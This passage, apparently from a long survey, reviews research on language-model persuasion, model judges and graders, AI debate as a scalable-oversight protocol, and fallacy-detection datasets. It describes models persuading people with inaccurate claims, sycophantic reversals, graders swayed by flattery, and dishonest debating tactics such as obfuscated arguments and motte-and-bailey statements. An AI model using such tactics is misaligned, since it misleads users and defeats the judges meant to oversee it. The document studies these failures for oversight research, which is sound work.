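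The benchmark also has no arguments for true answers, so it measures only the denominator of the ratio R, which is how often a tactic wins when the conclusion is false. An earlier debate experiment by Payandeh and colleagues (2024) comes closer to a comparison. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) cites its finding that models were convinced substantially more often when the persuader used fallacies. But Shen and colleagues object that the experiment used topics such as whether the school day should be longer. These questions have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

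### Graders and courts

Persuasion can also target a model that grades work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They added a sentence to some solutions to flatter the grader, claim that an expert had approved the work, or claim that the grader had supported similar reasoning before.

Every model gave inflated scores to some wrong solutions. The increases were small, averaging at most about 8% for a set of problems, in one case from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to the grader's past judgements had the strongest effect, while pleas for pity often left the score unchanged or lowered it. These sentences are not evidence of whether the maths is correct, because a student could attach any of them to a correct solution or a wrong one.

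Larger models were not much more resistant, unlike in LoFa. This may be because LoFa counts only questions the model has already answered correctly, while a grader that gives a wrong solution 3.88 out of 5 may never have found the mistake.

A maths grader should ignore flattery completely, but a court has to hear its advocates' arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a good judge must be open to a strong argument without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. They tested how 20 set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, manage this balance.

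Their cases were 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Each model judge then read the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the judge takes no notice of the advocacy. For a pair of advocates, they define persuadability as

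p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when the same one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

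A low score can have a good or a bad cause. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores with minimal reasoning, but it reversed 58% of its decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the parties. In a separate test, it first decided a case without hearing any arguments, then read an argument for the other side alone, and changed its decision 82% of the time. It seems to have scored low because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, changed its decision in only 17% of trials in each of these tests with medium reasoning, so its low score more probably reflects a view of its own.

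The form of the conversation also affected decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its decision 11% of the time when it read a contrary argument by itself. It did so 55% of the time when the conversation included its earlier decision and a user then argued against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. If so, a judge that rarely changes its decision after reading a contrary argument may still change it when a user disagrees.

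It is less clear why some advocates did better than others. Legal substance helped a little. When two copies of the same model argued against each other, the copy that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard.

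Suttle and Lillis don't say how persuadable a judge should be, which they regard as ultimately a political question. Their cases had no agreed answers to score the decisions against. Where a right answer exists, R is a clearer target than overall persuadability, because a good judge should often be persuaded by arguments for true conclusions and seldom by arguments for false ones.

### Missing a fallacy and being convinced by it

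A reader can see that the argument "More and more people keep ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful pets" appeals to popularity, but may find this harder to see if the argument also invites them to imagine the joy of watching a ferret dart around the room. Chen and colleagues had four models add emotional touches of this kind to 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC, a collection of labelled fallacies, without changing the reasoning, which produced 800 rewritten versions. For each original and rewritten argument, three readers named the fallacy (or "none") and the emotion they felt, and rated how convincing they found the argument from 1 to 5.

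The emotional wording made the fallacies harder to identify. The readers' F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and wrong labels and is 1 when every label is right, fell from 0.56 for the originals to about 0.48. The share of arguments they considered fallacious fell from 91% to 86%. But the rewritten arguments were hardly more convincing, gaining an average of 0.04 standard deviations. Readers gave most arguments the lowest possible rating, which means many readers remained unconvinced even when they couldn't say what was wrong.

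Arguments in which readers saw no fallacy got much higher ratings than the rest. Every argument in the set contained a fallacy, which some readers missed, so the result doesn't show that sound arguments persuade better. Noticing a fallacy may make an argument less convincing, but the result fits equally well with people looking less hard for faults when they already like the conclusion. The design also couldn't show whether readers were too suspicious, because a reader who called every argument fallacious would have been right every time.

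Testing whether fallacies persuade better than sound arguments requires showing both to comparable judges. Clark did this in his tests of the lying machine, and the sophisms were much more persuasive. But he used logic puzzles that were already known to mislead people's intuitions. We can't tell from his results how well a fallacy would compete with evidence from a clinical trial in an argument about Veltorin.

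### Models against champion debaters

The best evidence that models persuade people comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

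The models received one of eight sets of instructions at random. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Giving a model personal information about the listener added less than one point.

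*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, then compared models with expert debaters. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

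| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The models still led them by 4.1 points, but that lead disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. Without the restriction, a model's average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

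The advantage also appeared in a final experiment with real money, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control conversation, and a model increased it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments show that models can persuade people in text conversations. They can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones, since models in other experiments have talked people both into and out of conspiracy theories.

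### More claims, true or false

Both studies of political persuasion suggest that the number of factual claims matters. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, but the margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the listener's opinion most. Sending the highest-rated draft made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation. The prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

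The contest with debaters gave a similar result. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

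This resembles flooding Ruth with twelve reasons, but it may not be the same tactic. The researchers can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the claim that matters to a particular listener, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only in the third case would the number of claims itself be misleading people. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims alone, since the restriction made the models' messages shorter and slower as well.

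The number of arguments a side made had no consistent effect across the model judges in Suttle and Lillis's cases. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

An argument can contain a false claim without committing a fallacy, because a reasonable inference can start from an invented trial. A count of checkable claims doesn't show whether those claims support the conclusion. The studies therefore don't measure how much of the models' success came from fallacies. That success could be due to good evidence, false evidence, bad reasoning or a mixture.

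They do, however, give some reason to worry about R. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a speaker with no good evidence is at little disadvantage. But we can't calculate R from these experiments, because a political position such as support for a tax rise isn't simply true or false. Measuring R would take a similar experiment on questions with known answers, in which models argue for the right answer to some participants and the wrong one to others.

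### Outside the survey

Results from paid surveys may not carry over to ordinary life. The participants in the debater study had chosen to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get elsewhere. Outside a study, a voter can end the conversation and will usually hear from the other side as well. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to convince, so the results don't show that a model would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or doctor. A message's influence on a whole population may depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is.

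The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, most about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

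Some effect lasted that long, which is evidence against the sceptical explanation that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The follow-up doesn't show how talking to a model every day affects people, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

The fading of a changed opinion matters less when someone acts on it at once. An election campaign's effect has to last until polling day, but a shopping assistant's only has to last until the customer pays. Ruth came to the assistant of her own accord, ready to buy.

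## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

Suppose a second assistant had joined Ruth's conversation with the shopping assistant and tried to persuade her that Veltorin doesn't work. When the first assistant asked for a study showing that the capsule fails, the second could have pointed out that nobody has tested it. When the first asked what "works" means, the second could have replied that there was no evidence for Veltorin under any meaning. Ruth wouldn't have had to notice either tactic herself.

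In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed. Judges have mostly been more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But the benefit varies a lot, and some of it exists only because an unopposed consultant can leave a judge less accurate than they would be with no help. An equally capable opponent may also be unable to refute one kind of dishonest argument.

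### The claim that lying is harder

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a person picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They acknowledged that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

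"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination on every point, but if both debaters always make the strongest reply available, the judge needs to follow only one line of argument. Similarly, a novice can get a good idea of which of two Go players is stronger from the final score of one game.

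The method can also catch lies about very large calculations. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that. Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that perfect debaters could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains many that a judge could never check directly.

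The proof works only if Bob knows which half is wrong, so it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces this with a more realistic assumption, but its debaters have to write out the whole argument. The proposal also assumes that training will produce debaters who find the best replies, and that each debate will end in a statement the judge can assess correctly.

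A further premise is that debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. The experiment in the 2018 paper met this condition. Two programs debated the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw no others. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

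### An error that neither side can find

Bob caught the lie about primes because he knew the true counts. Suppose he and Alice are now arguing about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Alice claims it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of her ten claims is false.

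Bob knows that one claim is false, but he doesn't know which. If he picks a range at random, it really is empty nine times in ten. If he picks the right one, Alice divides it into ten again, and his overall chance of finding the error falls to one in a hundred. After six rounds it is one in a million. The judge therefore almost always checks a true statement, just as it would if the number were prime, so the ratio R for that check is barely above 1.

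Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and concluded that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater picks a reasonable-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon rests on several false claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

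Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge. Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy and factoring it is hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half complete, and a dishonest opponent could claim, as Bob does, that there must be a mistake somewhere. Ruth lost to the twelve reasons for buying Veltorin because her bus was leaving, but an obfuscated argument can defeat even an opponent who has plenty of time.

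Barnes and Christiano had remedies for simpler tactics. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, which Barnes and Christiano liken to a motte-and-bailey. They proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate. If the copy and the debater explain the statement differently, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. To stop debaters from asking the same question forever, they proposed deducting part of a debater's score each time it chooses what to discuss next.

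### Making the opponent give odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, now the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, now the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns more if his estimate favours her answer.
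2. Alice breaks the claim into a few smaller claims. She also bets that Bob's probability was too high or too low, or says that it was about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. If these don't fit his earlier probability, Alice wins or loses her bet in proportion to the difference.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
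5. When the claims are simple enough, human judgement settles the last bet.

In the argument about RSA-2048, Bob says there is no chance the number is prime. When Alice lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each of her claims that a range contains no factor then has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his estimate for the whole argument. Suppose Alice bets that 90% is too low for one range, and a person can check that range immediately. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

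If Alice did know, Bob would need to know too. The proof therefore assumes that he can use everything Alice can compute, plus some extra computation of his own. This extra computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each step, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

Bob can also use this method to cast doubt on a sound argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten steps, all correct. Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 90% chance of being right. He is only ten percentage points off on any step, so Alice earns little by exposing him. But suppose she concludes that most of twelve trials support a drug, and eight of them do. To deny this, Bob has to say that two of the eight are flawed. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he gives each a 25% chance of being flawed, which is a bigger error for Alice to expose.

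Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this difference with a number ρ. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For the ten steps ρ is 10, and for the trials it is 4. The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win only if ρ stays below a limit set in advance. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than ones that depend on every link in a chain, and it will reject some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. (The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined this condition.)

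Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both the prover and the estimator. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human at the last step. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and in a sample transcript its probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The prover barely changed during training, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

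Guan and Hou attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, and the researchers kept the arguments shallow to save computing. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so they couldn't have detected whether the protocol prevented it. They say the result doesn't refute the protocol.

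### Stories the judge can't read

Most early experiments with judges also used QuALITY. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave human judges one or two turns of argument about passages they couldn't read in full, and the arguments didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters read a story and quoted from it to a judge, who could question them but saw only the quoted passages. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy in which the consultant argued for the right answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were two copies of a language model, one defending the right answer and the other a convincing wrong one. Human judges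 who hadn't read the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Both kinds of judge were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

These experiments suit an honest debater unusually well because the judge is missing a fact that the debater can show. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program also checked each quotation against the story, so a dishonest debater could misinterpret a line but couldn't invent one. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman gives a similar reason why debaters trained to win don't simply make things up. They have to support factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

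*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, coding and logic. On these problems, the model judges could see the whole problem but were less able to solve it than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. But the advantage was smaller than in the reading experiments, since a judge that has already read the whole problem learns nothing new about it from quotations. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it had no reason to choose.

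### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on Covid, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about Covid and half with sceptical ones, such as that vaccines don't work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, for example that the coronavirus puts pregnant women at greater risk of severe illness. GPT-4o argued one side or both for three rounds, and the judges could ask it questions. The table shows how often the judges were right.

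| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's lead over consultancy among the sceptics was too small to distinguish from chance. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, the lead came largely from their abandoning correct answers less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

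The paper's figures also give a rough value of R. By the end of a consultancy, judges agreed with 84% of the consultants who defended the right verdict and 63% of those who defended the wrong one, a ratio of about 1.3. In debates, the right side won 70.1% of the time and the wrong side 29.9%, a ratio of about 2.3. These ratios partly reflect what the judges already thought, because their first guesses gave ratios of 1.6 before consultancy and 1.7 before debate. Consultancy therefore lowered the ratio, making the judges' agreement a poorer guide to the truth than their first guesses, while debate raised it.

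The comparison probably makes debate look slightly better than it is. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then.

Quotations protected the judges less in this experiment than in the reading tests. Rahman and colleagues gave the models misinformation as well as accurate sources, to imitate what people find online, so a debater could give a genuine link to a false article. This may be one reason the judges did worse than Khan and colleagues' human judges, who scored 88%, though the questions also differed.

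Rahman and colleagues repeated the Covid debates with model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it played the part of a particular human participant and the debaters knew which one. Only models judged a further set of claims about climate. On these claims too, a consultant defending the wrong verdict could sharply reduce accuracy, while debate gave steadier results.

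### Debaters who disagree with themselves

A debater that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines what happens when models argue against their own opinions. The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when they were reworded. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge. Neither the debaters nor the judge had private information. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy.

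All four models won more often when defending the view they had expressed beforehand, and they were also more persuasive on that side as consultants. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views. It picked the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever models were arguing. If most models think it is wrong to break a promise, the debater who says so has an advantage because the judge probably already agrees, whether or not the debater is being honest.

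Another of their results makes the simple interpretation doubtful. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same model, without being told which matched that model's opinion, and preferred the ones that didn't. It rated them clearer and more relevant.

When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won significantly more often than chance in every pairing but one. This is a reason to have both sides write at the same time, as many debate experiments do, since a judge may otherwise favor whoever speaks last.

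### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who isn't missing any information. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither setup requires a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

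In an earlier version of this work, Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They found that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

The new format did better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

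| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
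| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Compared with consultancy, debate raised plain accuracy by about 11 points for both logic pairs and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on code. In mathematics, it raised plain accuracy by 2.5 points for that pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The other three differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

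On mathematics, gpt-oss did better as a judge with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when it read the solution without any argument. The consultant's defence had made it more willing to accept wrong solutions, and debate only reversed that effect. For the logic problems and the stronger Qwen pair, debate beat both consultancy and reading the solution alone.

In the code and logic experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed after debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts after consultancies but only 31% after debates, where it tended to summarise the critic instead. In the three pairs where debate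 worked, it reduced the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions accepted as right, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Those checking rates come only from correct verdicts, so they don't show what a judge does when the critic is wrong. In their later results, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just agree with the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which could explain part of the drop.

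Letting the two sides answer each other made no difference. The critic's opening statement produced the whole benefit, and removing the later speeches left the results almost unchanged. (Rebuttals may be more useful when debaters learn by reinforcement, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn helped a weakened judge.)

One commenter objected that this is less a debate than a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial, since the critic chooses its own side and can agree with the proposer. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second opinion catches honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about an opponent who will use any tactic that works.

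### Which tactics the researchers recorded

The main results of the four earlier judge studies are verdicts, which show who won but not how. Elasky and colleagues analysed transcripts, but classified the judges' behaviour more closely than the debaters' tactics. Carro and colleagues had a model rate how clear, relevant and well supported by evidence the arguments were, and whether they attacked or defended. Barnes and Christiano described dishonest tactics most fully, but didn't report how often each one succeeded.

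Rahman and colleagues came closest to counting tactics. They had two models identify persuasion strategies in the transcripts and recorded those that both found. Debaters cited conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Both groups rarely used stories or appeals to empathy. Consultants defending the wrong verdict cited conflicting evidence somewhat less often than those defending the right one, and appealed to critical thinking somewhat more often.

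These labels don't separate fair moves from sophistical ones. "Conflicting evidence" would cover both Dr Mensah's clotting measurements and a link to a fabricated study. The counts also show how often debaters used a strategy, not how often it won. None of the judge studies marked the points where a debater shifted a claim or the burden of proof, so they can't show whether an opponent would have stopped the tactics that defeated Ruth.

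## How automated fallacy detectors work

Someone would have to read every transcript closely to count the tactics in those debates, so researchers would like a program to do it. The closest existing tool is a fallacy detector, which reports whether a piece of text contains a fallacy and usually which one.

To build a detector, developers choose a list of fallacies, collect and label text, and then either train a model on the labelled text or write instructions for an existing language model. They then compare the detector's answers with labels it hasn't seen. The best detectors now do fairly well on a short list of familiar fallacies in single comments. But the usual lists leave out most of the tactics that defeated Ruth. Those tactics take several turns to carry out, so a detector would have to follow the whole conversation to catch them.

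### Deciding and naming

A fallacy detector has to determine whether an argument is fallacious, which researchers call detection, and then name the fallacy, which they call classification. A program can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose a program answers "appeal to authority" whenever a text mentions a doctor. It would correctly name the fallacy in the assistant's warning that Veltorin is dangerous with warfarin because Dr Rowe, the television presenter, says so, but it would also flag Dr Mensah's sound warning.

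Detecting a fallacy seems to be harder than identifying which fallacy it is. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a classifier on CoCoLoFa, a collection of news comments with eight fallacy labels and a "none" label. When the classifier mislabeled a fallacious comment, it chose "none" 77% of the time and a different fallacy the rest of the time.

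### Choosing labels and finding text

Published lists of fallacies range from 13 entries to more than 300, and 300 definitions are too many to keep in mind while reading. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merges the labels from earlier datasets into a three-level taxonomy. The top level records only whether a text is fallacious. The middle level divides fallacies into appeals to emotion, fallacies of credibility and fallacies of logic, and the bottom level has more than twenty specific fallacies.

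Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion. Like the definition that Hamblin criticised, this one would count Mensah's warning as a fallacy. It also restricts the taxonomy to arguments, so they left out techniques such as repetition, and it excludes demands for definitions too.

The next step is to find examples. Argotario, an early dataset from 2017, covers five fallacies and came from an online game whose players wrote fallacious answers to questions. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (2024), which introduced CoCoLoFa, contrasts Argotario with LOGIC, whose examples come from educational websites, and with a Reddit collection that relies on other users' accusations of fallacy. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025)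 describes a competition that used text and audio from US presidential debates.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Size | Fallacy types | Non-fallacious examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (2021) | Forum comments | 8,576 texts | 8 | Yes |
| LOGIC (2022) | Mainly student quiz websites | 2,449 examples | 13 | No |
| MAFALDA (2023) | Earlier datasets, labelled afresh | 200 texts | More than 20 | 63 texts |
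| CoCoLoFa (2024) | Comments that crowd workers wrote with a language model's help | 7,706 comments | 8 | Yes |
| US presidential debates (2025) | Transcripts and recordings | 18,925 examples for detection, 3,388 for naming | 6 | Yes |

Quiz sites supply short, obvious examples, such as "You're too ugly to be class president!" Real comments are messier, and people who set out to write a fallacy don't always succeed. Singh and colleagues report that experts who checked 237 CoCoLoFa comments judged 12 of them "fallacy-like but valid". Every example in LOGIC is a fallacy, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector flags sound arguments.

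Missci, a dataset about misused science, records the missing step in an argument as well as the fallacy's name. Suppose a website claims that Veltorin restores memory and cites a paper on vitamin B12. The paper finds that people who lack B12 remember less. A reader who accepts the website's claim on this evidence has to assume that extra B12 also helps people who already have enough. *MisSynth* (2025) explains that Missci stores each such step as a passage of scientific context, the false assumption, and the type of fallacy. In an extended version, MissciPlus, a model must first find the relevant passage in the scientific paper.

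### How far annotators agree

People often disagree about whether a text contains a fallacy. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark half of 100 comments as fallacious. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.52.

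That is close to the 0.515 that Helwe and colleagues report for the Reddit collection, where agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. Agreement on an earlier version of the debate data was between 0.46 and 0.60 on a related measure. It was much higher, at 0.79, when annotators only had to spot personal attacks.

Some of these disagreements aren't mistakes. Helwe and colleagues describe someone who argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. An annotator who thinks the two results are unrelated would call this false causality. Another might think that winning once gives a candidate some advantage, and would call it causal oversimplification. MAFALDA accepts either answer, and 65 of its labelled passages have more than one acceptable label. Labelling the 200 texts this way took 130 hours.

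*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) introduces Faina, a dataset of Italian social media posts that preserves disagreements between annotators. Two experts made over 11,000 annotations and discussed them over several rounds to remove errors while keeping differences of judgement. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition based on Faina that treats the two experts' labels as equally valid.

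### Training a classifier or prompting a model

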